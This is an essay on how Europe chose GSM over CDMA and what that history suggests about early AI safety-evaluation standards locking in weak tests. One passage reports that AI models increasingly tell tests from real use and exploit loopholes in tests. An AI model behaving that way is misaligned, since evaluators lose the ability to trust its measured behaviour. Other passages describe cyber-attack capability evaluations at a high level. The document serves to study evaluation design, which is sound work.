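# GSM, CDMA and the risk that early AI safety-evaluation standards lock in weak tests

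## Standards, mandates and lock-in

GSM is a digital standard for mobile phones. European telephone administrations began work on it in 1982. In 1987, European governments agreed to keep radio spectrum free for one common digital system, and network operators from 13 countries committed to building GSM. *The launch of CDMA*, a company history from Ericsson, which was on the GSM side, dates the American company Qualcomm's first efforts to promote a rival radio technique, CDMA, to 1989. Irwin Jacobs, Qualcomm's chief executive, first presented CDMA to the industry on 6 June that year and suggested that it might carry 40 times the traffic of the analogue phones then in use. By November he had cut the figure to between 10 and 20 times. This account comes from Jacobs himself, who had a commercial interest in CDMA, in a letter that Gregson (1996) published as *Qualcomm Exec Argues WSJ Story*.

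Governments are now writing rules for testing AI models, also at an early stage. An AI safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. Most such testing is voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with advisers from over 30 countries. The report describes a dilemma in which acting too soon can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed in the meantime. The GSM case may be a warning about acting too soon, depending on what kind of standard GSM was, what kept it in place, and in what sense it was worse than CDMA.

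### Three routes to a standard

A standard is an agreed specification that many parties follow so that their products or measurements are compatible. *Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) lists three ways a standard can arise. First, buyers and makers may converge on a product, making it the de facto standard, often while one company still owns it. Second, firms may develop a specification jointly. Third, an official body may impose a standard, or a regional or international standards organisation may agree on one.

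A standard from an international body binds nobody until a law or contract refers to it. A mandate, in the strict sense, is a legal rule that either requires a standard or reserves a necessary resource for those who use it. Europe used the second kind. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987) obliged member states to set aside two radio bands exclusively for a digital phone service built "to a common specification" across the Community. The directive does not name GSM or outlaw rivals, but a phone company with a different design could not run it in those bands.

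The United States moved from a mandated standard to market choice. Its regulator approved a single analogue standard in the early 1980s, but in the mid-1990s it let operators choose among four digital standards, including GSM and CDMA. GSM itself combined several routes, since it was developed jointly, then adopted through an agreement among operators, and supported by spectrum law. The mixture matters because each kind of standard is changed or abandoned differently. Customers can leave a market standard one at a time, and the members of an industry agreement can amend it among themselves, but a mandate stays in force until lawmakers change it.

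A standard can be called open, as GSM often is, and still require companies to pay for patents. ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, says in its *Definition of "Open Standards"* that an open standard needs a published text, a consensus process that reasonably admits all interested parties, and patent licences for every applicant on non-discriminatory terms, which may include payment. Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen (2000) found in *Intellectual Property Rights, Strategic Technology Agreements and Market Structure* that GSM contains many patents that are essential to making a GSM product. Bekkers and West (2006) reported in *The effect of strategic patenting on cumulative innovation in UMTS standardization* that firms claimed 140 patents as essential to GSM. The royalties went to a small subset of the companies that had shaped the standard, and firms that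 arrived later faced a high barrier.

An open process does not guarantee everyone an equal say. The European standards institute ETSI, which took over the GSM work in 1989, weighted votes by a firm's European turnover and required 71% of the weighted vote for a decision. Gandal and colleagues conclude that this favoured European manufacturers. A government can also make an open standard mandatory as easily as a closed one.

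### Why a standard stays in use

The QWERTY keyboard is the familiar example of lock-in. Puffert's *Path Dependence* retells the economist Paul David's history of the layout. Its designers wanted, in part, to stop the keys of an early typewriter from jamming. That typewriter soon disappeared, but the layout survived because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because they could hire people who knew them, and learners chose QWERTY because offices had the machines.

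A network effect is the gain each user of a standard gets when others use it too. For a keyboard layout, the installed base is the trained typists and the machines already on desks. If a better layout appears, typists who learn it will find few machines that use it, and offices that buy those machines will find few typists trained on them. Everyone might gain by switching together, but each would lose by switching alone. Lock-in occurs when this keeps a standard in use even though a better one exists.

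Lock-in, by definition, requires a better alternative, and the keyboard example may not have one. The usual candidate is the Dvorak layout of the 1930s, but the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reviewed the experiments behind its reputation and judged them dubious. The ergonomic studies they cite instead give Dvorak an advantage of 2 to 6% at most. If they are right, retraining typists would never pay for itself, and the existing layout is good enough. A standard's long life is therefore weak evidence of lock-in. One has to show how much better the alternative was and what switching would have cost, which is harder for GSM than popular versions of the story suggest.

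The usual lock-in argument is also weaker for phones than for keyboards, because phone networks interconnect. A customer of an American CDMA network can call a customer of a GSM network. Gandal and colleagues argue that interconnection can therefore substitute for a shared standard, as long as each network covers enough ground. A shared standard still lets people use their own phones on other networks, such as when roaming abroad, and it makes equipment cheaper and more varied, since factories can make more of each item. These gains are real, but they don't force every caller in the world onto one system.

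### The parts of a mobile system

The cost of switching depends on how much of the mobile system has to change. GSM and CDMA differ most in the air interface, the part of the standard that governs the radio link between a phone and a nearby base station. GSM uses time-division multiple access (TDMA), in which callers share a radio channel by taking turns in time slots too short for anyone to notice. Under code-division multiple access (CDMA), many callers transmit at the same time across one wide channel. Each call carries its own code, and a receiver that knows the code can pick out that call while the rest resembles noise.

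The core network consists of the exchanges and databases behind the base stations, which route calls, track each phone's location and supply billing data. The SIM card is a small removable chip that holds the subscriber's identity and a secret key, which the core network uses to check that the caller is a genuine customer. Because the identity is on the card, a GSM subscriber can move the card to a new phone and keep the same subscription.

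Some of these parts are hard to change separately because they have to match each other. Puffert explains the long life of railway gauges by the fit between track and wheels. They wear out at different times, so each replacement has to match whatever is still in service, and the gauge outlasts the equipment built to it. Phones and base stations also have to match, across the air interface. The core network and the SIM card are less tightly tied to the radio link, and an operator may be able to replace one and keep the others. Whether Europe was locked into GSM is therefore a separate question for each part. GSM is also a second-generation (2G) standard, from the generation that brought digital voice. 3G then brought early mobile data and 4G brought broadband, and with each new generation Europe could change some parts and keep others.

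### One safety evaluation, from threat to decision

A safety evaluation also has several parts, and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the evaluation firm Pattern Labs, advises starting with the decision that the result will inform. In its example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might help software developers with no security background attack critical infrastructure. The official is particularly worried about developers who work there. They can already program and know the site, so testing for those skills would be pointless. They lack the ability to get from one machine to others inside the network while running harmful code, so that is the capability to measure. The last step before building any task is to set a threshold, in this case code that spreads through the network and does damage,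 such as wiping a server, in 10% of attempts. The paper recommends that experts agree on this number beforehand, because arguing about it after the results are in is much worse.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a real test of this kind, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has about 20 machines in four sub-networks, and the goal is to reach a protected database. The model starts without passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

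In April 2026 the testers gave the task to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and that it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

Mythos Preview scored 30% if only complete attacks count, but about 69% if individual steps count. Gekker and colleagues would choose the measure to suit the threat, using complete attacks for a model acting alone and partial progress for a model that helps a human attacker through the difficult steps. The 30% score is well above the 10% threshold in their example, but the comparison would be unfair. They would set the threshold against the security products that real infrastructure uses, whereas AISI's network had no active defenders and the model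 was not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but that they could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Anthropic released the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work, because in its own testing the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company's written safety policy did not require the restriction. People made the decision by judging the evidence, without a set pass mark. The evidence later changed. AISI reported that a newer version of the same model completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and, in three of ten, solved a second network that the earlier version had failed to solve.

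A government could standardise some or all of the testing process, the measurement method and the test content. A process standard would require developers to test for attack skills before release but let them choose the test. A standard measurement method would also set how testers run, score and report the test, including the number of attempts, the amount of computing and whether partial progress counts. The test content is the 32-step network itself and any pass mark. A rule can fix the process and leave the other two open, much as an operator can keep its core network and change the radio link.

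### Three senses of "inferior"

A standard can already be inferior when people adopt it, if a better option was known or could have been found with reasonable effort. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis call an outcome a genuine economic error only when a known and feasible improvement goes unused. They doubt that such cases last, since whoever sees the better option can usually profit by persuading others to switch. AI testing still has some small examples. Several groups measured models' hacking skills with puzzles from a student security competition, but Gekker and colleagues point out that some of these puzzles have little to do with security. One requires finding a route through a maze, and anyone who read it could have seen the problem from the start.

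A standard can also be worse than what came later. The dates suggest this about GSM, though that judgement depends on what European engineers could have known in 1987. Liebowitz and Margolis do not count it as an error, because nobody can choose an option whose merits are still unknown. AISI's undefended network is heading the same way. It was a demanding test in April 2026, but its builders were already writing that networks without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the strongest models, and they plan harder ones. Liebowitz and Margolis would also call it an avoidable error if people came to understand that switching would bring more than it costs and still did not switch. Europe could therefore have been wrong to keep GSM some years later, even if it was right to choose it in 1987.

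The remaining sense is that a standard can be worse for a purpose nobody considered when it was chosen. This is easy to overlook because it doesn't require a better rival. George Stephenson, the English railway engineer, took his track gauge from horse-drawn coal carts at a few mines near Newcastle, and passenger trains now run on the same gauge at 300 kilometres an hour. Puffert reports that most engineers would have preferred a broader gauge. For GSM, the most likely such purpose is mobile data. The 1987 directive defined the new service by its digital voice signals, and CDMA networks went on to offer more and better data services than GSM networks, according to Gandal and colleagues. This doesn't show how far GSM's designers had data in mind.

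Early standards for AI safety evaluation may not account for models that can tell they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. An unchanged evaluation designed on the assumption that models behave the same way in both settings can therefore lose its value before anyone has written a better one.

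## How Europe chose GSM and made it binding

Western Europe's first mobile networks were analogue, and most were incompatible with each other. The Nordic countries shared a system called NMT, Britain adapted an American design, and France and Germany each built their own. Because the market was split, phones stayed expensive and nobody could use one phone across the continent. In *The Creation of Standards for Global Mobile Communication*, Hillebrand, Rosenbrock and Hauser (2013) count only 7.4 million analogue subscribers in Western Europe at the end of 1993, in a population of more than 300 million.

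In 1979 a world radio conference opened a band around 900 MHz to mobile phones. Western Europe's postal and telephone administrations cooperated through a body called CEPT. In June 1982 the Dutch administration warned CEPT that countries would soon fill the band with more incompatible systems, and that this was the last chance in the century to build a common one. The Nordic administrations backed the proposal, and CEPT set up a working group, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, from which GSM took its name.

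The group's prospects looked poor. Its chairman, Haug (2007), recalls in *The Road To GSM* that CEPT's 26 countries rarely reached unanimity and often followed its voluntary standards badly. Dupuis (2007), the head of the French delegation, writes in *Operators’ cooperation in early GSM standardisation* that most delegates came from state-owned monopolies that also regulated their own markets and protected their national equipment makers. Sakhuja (1995) reports in *Air Interface Standards for Digital Mobile Cellular Systems*, a thesis that draws on interviews with participants, that European manufacturers could attend only by invitation and non-European manufacturers could not attend at all.

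Part of the purpose was industrial. The Council of the European Communities wrote in its *Council Recommendation of 25 June 1987* that a European market in phones would help Community companies "maintain and improve their presence on world markets". France and Germany had planned a joint analogue system. They dropped it in 1984, committed themselves to whatever standard the group produced, and put about $25 million into joint research that they hoped would shape that standard.

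### The Paris trials

In the winter of 1986–87, CNET, the French telephone administration's research laboratory, tested eight experimental radio systems in Paris, four from the Franco-German programme and four from the Nordic countries. According to Ericsson's *Eight contestants*, each candidate had a week. The large companies arrived with convoys of trucks. Elab, a small Norwegian institute with no factory, sent two engineers with their equipment in two wooden crates, and its system came first.

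The group had agreed on six criteria beforehand:

- efficient use of the radio spectrum
- voice quality
- suitability for hand-held phones
- suitability for data
- cost of the phones
- cost of the network

A new system had to be at least as good as the existing analogue ones on every criterion and clearly better on at least one. Stephen Temple, a British official, had proposed this rule.

Data was one of GSM's stated purposes from the start. The 1987 directive does not mention data services, but in the recommendation the Council asked for one by 1991, while expecting voice to matter most at first. The engineers then ran short of time, and the first GSM networks offered telephony and call forwarding. Hillebrand and colleagues report that all the data services needed further work in the second phase of the standard.

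To compare how efficiently the systems used spectrum, the testers measured how much bandwidth each one needed per bit and how much interference it could withstand. Interference tolerance matters because a network reuses the same frequencies in different places. If a system tolerates more interference, base stations on the same frequency can stand closer together, and the network can carry more calls in the same area. A system that uses more bandwidth per call can still carry more calls in that area if it reuses frequencies closely enough, and the designers of the wideband candidates were counting on this.

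The trials showed that digital radio was better than analogue, and that speech sent at about 13,000 bits per second sounded as good as a fixed line. They also narrowed the options for sharing spectrum among callers, although accounts of the candidates differ. Sakhuja counts five pure TDMA systems and three that used some CDMA. Ericsson describes all eight as TDMA, two with 2 MHz channels and six with 300 kHz channels. In both accounts, the remaining dispute was between wide channels shared by many callers and narrow ones shared by a few.

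The main wideband candidate was CD900, which the French manufacturer Alcatel and its German partner SEL had developed in Stuttgart. Dupuis describes it as wideband CDMA with direct-sequence spreading, in which the transmitter multiplies the signal by a much faster code to spread it across a wide band. Elsewhere in the same presentation he calls it wideband TDMA. Both labels could be right if callers took turns in time slots and the code spread each burst across the channel, which would fit Sakhuja's description of mixed systems. If so, CD900 shared a technique with the CDMA that Qualcomm presented two years later, but it was a different system.

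### Madeira and the working assumption

The delegations met at Funchal, on Madeira, from 16 to 20 February 1987. According to Sakhuja, the French and German ministers telephoned their representatives the night before the vote and told them to try to block the narrowband design. Thirteen delegations favoured narrowband, and only France and Germany favoured wideband.

That majority did not settle the matter, because a common European system would have made little sense without France and Germany. Temple suggested that the meeting adopt narrowband as a "working assumption" rather than name a winner, continue the engineering on that basis and leave room for later improvements. Haug says in Ericsson's *Diplomacy required* that this let the French and German representatives protect themselves, since nobody had formally overruled their ministers. Dupuis remembers two working assumptions, one for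 each design, but also recalls that the group's radio engineers spent the spring refining the narrowband design, so the provisional choice was already becoming harder to reverse.

Germany gave way first. A few days after Madeira, its telephone administration held a two-day technical review in Darmstadt, where two teams argued for the rival designs before its director-general. The German manufacturer Siemens supported narrowband and brought Ericsson engineers as its experts. Siemens had a stake in the outcome because it had secretly agreed to buy Ericsson base stations and resell them to the German operator. On 17 March the German minister announced that the country would adopt narrowband.

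France held out longer, largely because of Alcatel. Ericsson's *All agreed* dates Alcatel's change of mind to a seminar in Brussels on 7 and 8 April, where its head of mobile technology found that everyone else would go ahead with or without Alcatel. The French then obtained changes to the error correction and to the modulation, the way the radio wave carries the bits. Östen Mäkitalo, an engineer at the Swedish telephone administration, calls these changes trivial and says the others accepted them for the sake of appearances. But Hillebrand and colleagues write that the new modulation made room for more efficient error correction. France also insisted on slow frequency hopping, in which a call keeps moving from one frequency to another.

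The ministers then signed their agreement in Bonn on 19 May 1987. According to Ericsson, 15 countries signed it, but the Science Museum's *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987* lists four signatories, for Britain, France, Germany and Italy. The ministers agreed that Europe should have a single standard and that operators in their countries would cooperate to offer service by 1991. At Britain's request, they also called for a memorandum to commit the operators themselves.

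### Why the wideband system lost

Wideband lost partly because of its measured performance. Its designers had hoped to make up for the extra bandwidth by reusing frequencies more often, but Sakhuja reports that this recovered only part of the lost capacity. The wideband phones also used more power, a serious drawback for handheld phones. The candidates that used CDMA could not yet deliver acceptable voice quality at the efficiency the group required.

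The commercial objections depended on what each country wanted from the network. A wideband base station is cheaper per caller, because one receiver serves many calls, but its signal does not reach as far. Wideband therefore suits crowded cities but is expensive to deploy across the countryside. The Nordic operators assumed they would cover the whole population, whereas the French and German supporters of wideband were thinking of cities, motorways and fast trains. The wideband system would have looked better under different priorities, and its faster channels would also have been easier to adapt to high-speed data.

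The wideband system was also harder to fit into the available spectrum. GSM could have at most 25 MHz in each direction, and in many countries analogue networks already occupied 10 MHz of that. Ericsson's *Wideband versus narrowband* explains that the wideband system needed blocks of 6 MHz, which its designers could reduce to 5. The remaining 15 MHz would then have held three blocks, in which the existing operator would have had to move its customers gradually from analogue and the government would have had to fit any new competitors. Narrow channels let operators convert a little spectrum at a time.

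Control over the standard also mattered. Dupuis saw the Madeira meeting as a conflict between two ways of making a standard. Most delegations wanted to design one in committee from work that many of them had contributed to, while Alcatel offered a finished radio technology that worked well but was to a significant extent proprietary. Adopting it would have given Alcatel a head start in every European market. This probably helped to unite the other delegations, but it is unlikely to have decided the result alone. Sakhuja reports that French and German engineers also thought the revised narrowband system was better but had instructions not to say so. Ericsson and Haug were on the winning side, so their accounts need some caution, but Dupuis represented France and gives much the same account.

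### Which instrument bound whom

Dupuis complains that the European Commission "did not help much", because its experts doubted that the group would reach a consensus and questioned whether digital technology was feasible. The telephone administrations had already chosen the radio method by the time the Council legislated in June 1987. The commitment to GSM then rested on several instruments, none of which bound everyone.

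| Instrument | Whom it bound | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Bonn agreement, May 1987 | Four governments, politically | Support for a single standard, with service by 1991 |
| Recommendation 87/371/EEC, June 1987 | Nobody in law; it advised governments and telephone administrations | Service by 1991, major cities by 1993, main routes between them by 1995 |
| Directive 87/372/EEC, June 1987 | Member states of the European Community | Two radio bands reserved for the common service |
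| Operators' memorandum, September 1987 | The operators that signed | Networks built to the common standard, opening in 1991 |
| Supply contracts, autumn 1988 | Individual operators and their suppliers | Delivery of GSM networks |
| ETSI specifications, from 1989 | Nobody by themselves; the operators' commitments gave them force | Detailed compatibility between phones and networks |

The directive required less than is often assumed. The Council of the European Communities told member states to reserve 905–914 MHz and 950–959 MHz exclusively for the new service by 1 January 1991, which gave it 9 MHz in each direction, a little over a third of the full band. Governments also had to prepare plans for the service to expand into the rest of the band as quickly as commercial demand required. The directive did not require any operator to buy GSM equipment, and it did not cover spectrum outside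 the band, so a government could in principle have licensed a different system there.

The Council also left the radio technique open. It reserved the bands for a service with a common specification, digital voice and access for users from other member states. On a plain reading, the operators could have replaced TDMA with another technique and kept the same spectrum if they all agreed. No operator could do this alone. The directive therefore protected coordination among operators more than TDMA itself, though in practice protecting coordination also preserved TDMA. The Council set no expiry date and scheduled only one review, a Commission report on implementation due by the end of 1996. It did not open the bands to other systems until 2009.

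Fifteen operators from 13 countries signed the memorandum in Copenhagen on 7 September 1987, according to *Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old* (2007), published by the operators' trade association, GSMA. Temple, who led the drafting, explains in Ericsson's account that the signatories promised to base their next networks on the agreed standard and to open them in 1991. Manufacturers therefore knew that there would be a market and when it would open. Most other Western European operators joined later that year, including operators outside the Community, where the directive did not apply.

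Hillebrand and colleagues call the memorandum a voluntary commitment. They place the "point of no return" a year later, in autumn 1988, when operators signed ten contracts for network equipment. After that, changing the standard would have meant cancelling these orders as well as breaking the commitment. Ericsson's *Run-up to the GSM premiere* reports that only two operators were ready on the planned launch date of 1 July 1991, but the delay did not lead the others to reconsider GSM.

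Governments tightened the commitment by giving national licences to competing pairs of operators explicitly to use GSM (Temple, 2007, *GSM MOU*). Temple singles out Mannesmann, a newcomer to the German market, as the company that did most to get phones into production. Unlike established operators, Mannesmann had no analogue service to sell while it waited for GSM phones.

ETSI took over the specification work from CEPT in 1989. Under CEPT, manufacturers had been able to join the work only from 1987, as part of an operator's delegation. At ETSI they became members in their own right. Foreign companies with a European address could join too, so the American company Motorola took part and now had a vote, weighted like the others by European turnover. But ETSI inherited a radio design that was already two years old. In January 1990 it froze the first phase of the standard, which ran to about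 5,000 pages. After that, engineers could correct errors and fill gaps, but new features had to wait for the next phase.

### How open GSM was

Anyone could obtain the GSM specifications. Iversen (2001), in *Patenting and Voluntary Standards*, writes that they were deliberately more detailed than necessary, so that newcomers and companies in foreign markets could build the system with little difficulty. Iversen considers the standard close to a public good for this reason, since one company's use of it takes nothing away from another's. The patents, however, remained private property.

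France and Germany had planned to share the patents from their joint research without royalties. The operators then tried to use the memorandum to give all suppliers similar terms, but Temple concedes they "did not entirely succeed". The dispute began in 1988, when the operators were buying their first networks and needed suppliers to accept those terms. Motorola refused. It preferred to exchange licences with a few large rivals whose patents it needed.

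These exchanges worked well for the big suppliers, and Temple credits them with spreading the technology among the main European manufacturers. A smaller company with no patents to offer was in a much weaker position. A single firm with enough essential patents could decide who entered the early GSM market. Bekkers, Verspagen and Smits write in *Intellectual property rights and standardization* that the standard's designers had given patents a lot of attention, mainly so that no one owner could hold up or block the standard.

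The operators' group found a temporary arrangement. ETSI took it over in 1989 but didn't turn it into an interim patent policy until November 1994. By then GSM networks had been running for more than two years and the large suppliers had made their deals. Sakhuja estimated in 1995 that European manufacturers held 70 to 80% of the market for GSM phones and base stations. Motorola was the only non-European company with a significant share.

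### CDMA arrived after the commitment

Qualcomm first presented CDMA to the industry in June 1989, two years after the Bonn agreement. Operators had signed their first large contracts the previous autumn. Qualcomm's system was therefore not available for Europe to consider in 1987. The Paris testers did see other candidates that used CDMA, but they found the technology immature. American engineers reached the same conclusion in 1988, and the industry committee that wrote the first American digital standard also chose TDMA.

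Waiting for CDMA would have meant a long delay when Europe's busiest operators were already running out of capacity. Qualcomm expected to bring its first products to market at the end of 1995, more than four years after GSM's planned launch. In 1987, European operators could not have known that such a system would appear at all.

The Americans made a similar technical choice, but in 1988 their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, allowed operators to use alternative technologies in the spectrum they already had. Sakhuja suggests that under a compulsory American standard Qualcomm might never have developed CDMA commercially, since nobody could have bought it. The regulator could be flexible because American analogue phones already worked across the country, and every new digital phone had to work on the analogue networks too. Customers could therefore still make calls away from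 home even if the digital systems turned out to be incompatible.

Europe had no shared analogue network to fall back on, so permitting several digital systems would have endangered the cross-border service that GSM was meant to create. But requiring a single system made it harder to introduce new technologies. A European operator that wanted to try CDMA in the reserved bands after 1989 would have had to persuade the other operators to adopt it as a new common specification, or persuade the Council to change the law.

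## How much better CDMA was

Qualcomm's main argument for CDMA was capacity, the number of calls a network can carry in a given amount of spectrum. *Jacobs's Patter* (Hardy, 1996), a Wall Street Journal article, reported three estimates of CDMA's capacity relative to analogue. Irwin Jacobs of Qualcomm said it was about 15 times as high. Motorola, which was building CDMA equipment, said eight times. George Schmitt, president of the phone company Omnipoint, said "two or three". Schmitt backed TDMA and had lost his previous job for refusing to back CDMA.

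All three had a commercial interest, but that alone does not explain such a wide gap. CDMA's capacity also depends on conditions that vary between networks, such as how much of a call people spend talking and how precisely the phones control their transmission power.

### How each system shares the spectrum

GSM divides its band into 200 kHz channels and each channel into time slots of 577 microseconds. Eight callers share each channel, and each phone transmits in every eighth slot. Callers in the same cell, the area one base station serves, therefore hardly interfere with each other.

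Interference comes from other cells. If a neighbouring cell uses the same channel, some phone there will be transmitting in the same slot. That phone may be far away and harmless, or close enough to the border to ruin the call. *Cellular systems*, an engineering textbook chapter, explains that this unpredictability makes it impractical for neighbouring cells to share a channel, even if the average interference would be tolerable. Operators therefore keep other cells between any two that use the same frequencies. The American analogue system divided its channels among groups of seven cells, so each cell had a seventh of the spectrum.

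A CDMA phone uses all of a much wider channel, about 1.25 MHz in the IS-95 standard. In simplified form, it sends each bit as a run of 128 short pulses, called chips, whose signs follow the caller's code. The base station multiplies the incoming signal by the same code and adds up the results. That caller's chips then all have the same sign and reinforce each other, while other callers' chips are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel. This improves the ratio of signal to interference by a factor of 128.

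A phone in the next cell adds a little more interference of the same kind. The total comes from many phones, so it stays close to its average wherever any one of them is. Every CDMA cell can therefore use the entire band. This also makes planning simpler than in GSM, where an operator that adds a base station has to reassign the channels of the cells around it.

The cancellation is imperfect, so it works only if all the signals arrive at about the same strength. The signal from a phone beside the base station can arrive thousands of times stronger than the signal from a phone at the edge of the cell and drown it out. Engineers call this the near-far problem. In IS-95, the base station measures each phone's signal and, 800 times a second, sends the phone a one-bit command to raise or lower its power by one decibel, or about a quarter. Hardy credits Jacobs's patented power control with making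 CDMA usable for mobile phones.

### Calculating the capacity

Suppose that N callers share one cell and that the base station receives them all equally strongly. Each call competes with N − 1 others, so its signal is 1/(N − 1) times as strong as the interference. The code improves this ratio by W/R, the bandwidth divided by the bit rate. To recover the speech, the receiver needs the improved ratio to be at least E, the required signal-to-interference ratio per bit. If background noise is negligible, the largest possible number of callers is

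N = 1 + (W/R) / E

Qualcomm worked through an example in *An Overview of the Application of Code Division Multiple Access (CDMA)* (1992). Each phone sends 9,600 bits per second, and E is 7 decibels, or a factor of 5. The channel carries 1.2288 million chips per second, which makes W/R 128. The formula then allows 26 calls. GSM can fit six channels into the same 1.25 MHz and carry 48 calls, so in an isolated cell CDMA has about half of GSM's capacity.

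CDMA overtakes GSM only once the calculation includes pauses in speech, neighbouring cells and directional antennas. Qualcomm assumed that each person talks for 40% of a call. A CDMA phone transmits less during the pauses, which immediately reduces interference for everyone else. A TDMA phone's slot stays reserved during the pauses, because reassigning it for such a short time is impractical. Phones in other cells add interference, which reduces CDMA's capacity to about 60% of what it would be without them. Operators can also divide a cell into three sectors, each with an antenna that receives from only a third of the phones. This would triple capacity, but overlap between the antennas reduces the gain to a factor of 2.55.

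| Step | Factor | Calls per cell in 1.25 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated cell | 128 / 5 | 26 |
| Pauses in speech | × 2.5 | 64 |
| Interference from other cells | × 0.6 | 38 |
| Three sectors | × 2.55 | 98 |

The same 1.25 MHz holds 41 analogue channels of 30 kHz. Divided among seven cells, they provide about six calls per cell, so CDMA carries about 16 times as many. GSM's capacity depends on how closely its cells can reuse frequencies. Each cell can carry 12 calls if four cells divide the frequencies, or 16 if three do. In theory, CDMA therefore has six to eight times GSM's capacity.

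Qualcomm's engineers had published a fuller analysis the year before. *On the Capacity of a Cellular CDMA System* (Gilhousen and colleagues, 1991) claimed a "many-fold increase in capacity" over analogue and even over competing digital systems. Singla's class presentation at Stanford, *Capacity of Cellular CDMA*, gives the engineers' inputs and results. They used the same bandwidth and the same 7 decibels, but 8,000 bits per second and a speaker who talks three-eighths of the time. They got 36 calls per sector, or 108 per cell, which is 18 times the analogue figure and six times the TDMA figure. The TDMA system here appears to be the American one, which fits three calls into each analogue channel, not GSM.

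With the 1991 inputs, the simple formula would give about 170 calls per cell. The paper's result is lower, probably because it includes a safety margin. The formula uses averages, so a network that admitted that many callers would often be overloaded because more of them than average were talking at once.

In *Erlang Capacity of a Power Controlled CDMA System*, Viterbi and Viterbi (1993) calculated how much traffic each system could handle while blocking only 1 or 2% of calls. In 12.5 MHz, one sector could carry an average of 12 simultaneous calls with analogue, 47 with American TDMA and 258 with CDMA. They took their signal ratios from field trials and found that imperfect power control reduced capacity by only about a fifth. Both worked for Qualcomm, and they assumed that TDMA needed the same groups of seven cells as analogue. In a footnote they acknowledged that planners outside North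 America had proposed groups of four or three, but objected that nobody had yet tested these widely in the field.

Another weakness of the simple formula and the 1993 calculation is that they cover only the uplink, from the phones to the base station. Viterbi and Viterbi considered this the limiting direction, but *Cellular systems* identifies the downlink as the bottleneck in IS-95. On the downlink, a phone receives interference from a few powerful base stations nearby instead of many low-power phones, so the interference averages out less well. This may be one reason real networks fell short of the formula.

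A different model can reverse the ranking. *On the uplink capacity of cellular CDMA and TDMA over nondispersive channels*, a 1999 Bell Labs paper, calculates that CDMA needs about ten times as much bandwidth as TDMA for the same error rate in fully loaded cells. But its model omits one of CDMA's real advantages, which is that a CDMA receiver can combine the delayed echoes from buildings and hills into a stronger signal.

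### What the networks delivered

Field measurements led Jacobs to cut his first claim to between 10 and 20 times the capacity of analogue. Qualcomm then built a trial network with six cell sites in San Diego and reported an average of 15 times. The trial had only 70 phones, enough to fill two sectors at the promised capacity, and Qualcomm had to inject artificial interference for some of its tests. The trial was good evidence that CDMA worked, but weaker evidence of how a full network would perform.

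In the 1996 letter that Gregson published, Jacobs gave commercial figures from Hong Kong. Per megahertz per base station, the networks had 11 subscribers on analogue, 85 on GSM and 283 on CDMA. By this measure, CDMA was about 26 times as good as analogue but only 3.3 times as good as GSM. Jacobs noted that the networks were not yet full, so the figures may reflect how many customers the operators had signed up more than how many calls the networks could carry.

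Bill Frezza, an analyst and critic of CDMA, claimed that the operator AirTouch had to install CDMA at all of its Los Angeles sites to get full coverage, although it had expected to need only a third of them (Gregson 1996, *CDMA Waiting Continues On*). Frezza still worked for Ericsson three days a month.

Some engineers also complained that the speech coder in Qualcomm's calculations, which used 8,000 bits per second, made voices sound poor. AirTouch admitted that customers were waiting for a better one that used 13,000. According to the formula, the higher bit rate reduces the number of calls by roughly a third, so part of the promised capacity had depended on a voice quality that customers did not want.

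Later industry figures also need some care. In *CDMA2000*, a presentation for the CDMA Development Group, Gawora (2003) put IS-95 at 14 times the capacity of analogue and more than twice that of GSM. The group, a trade association whose members included Qualcomm, took its data from a Deutsche Bank study of May 2002. The presentation's chart seems to contradict the first figure. It appears to show 8 users in 5 MHz for analogue, 21 to 23 for GSM and 51 to 66 for IS-95, which would give IS-95 only six to eight times the capacity of analogue. The ratio of 14 fits CDMA2000, the successor to IS-95, for which the chart shows 105 to 120 users.

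The best available figures for IS-95 are probably six to eight times the capacity of analogue, which is close to Motorola's 1996 estimate, and two to three times that of basic GSM, which is close to Jacobs's ratio from Hong Kong. These figures come largely from companies that sold CDMA. Engineers without a commercial stake in it have been even more sceptical. Lecture notes for Stanford University's *EE360*, a course on wireless communication, describe the efficiency of second-generation TDMA and CDMA systems as "comparable" and state that all the techniques have roughly the same capacity in practice.

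### How GSM narrowed the gap

Slow frequency hopping gave GSM some of the averaging that CDMA gets from its wide channel. A hopping phone changes frequency after each frame of eight slots, about 217 times a second. Reflections can weaken an entire 200 kHz channel at once, so a stationary phone in a bad spot can lose its signal for the whole call unless it hops to a frequency that works. GSM also spreads each piece of speech over eight successive bursts, so error correction can usually repair the damage from a few bad ones.

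Hopping also spreads out the interference from other cells. On a fixed channel, the same phone may interfere strongly with a call for minutes. If neighbouring cells hop in different patterns, the interference comes from a different phone on each hop, and most of those phones are far away or transmitting weakly. Operators can then reuse frequencies in cells that are closer together, which gives each cell more channels.

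According to the French delegate Dupuis, the GSM standard nearly left out frequency hopping. The French telephone administration had awarded a development contract for it in 1985 only after a long internal argument, and most other delegations feared its complexity. France insisted on it in 1987. At Madeira, the delegations agreed that operators could choose whether to use hopping, so every phone had to support it. Operators could therefore turn it on later without replacing their customers' phones.

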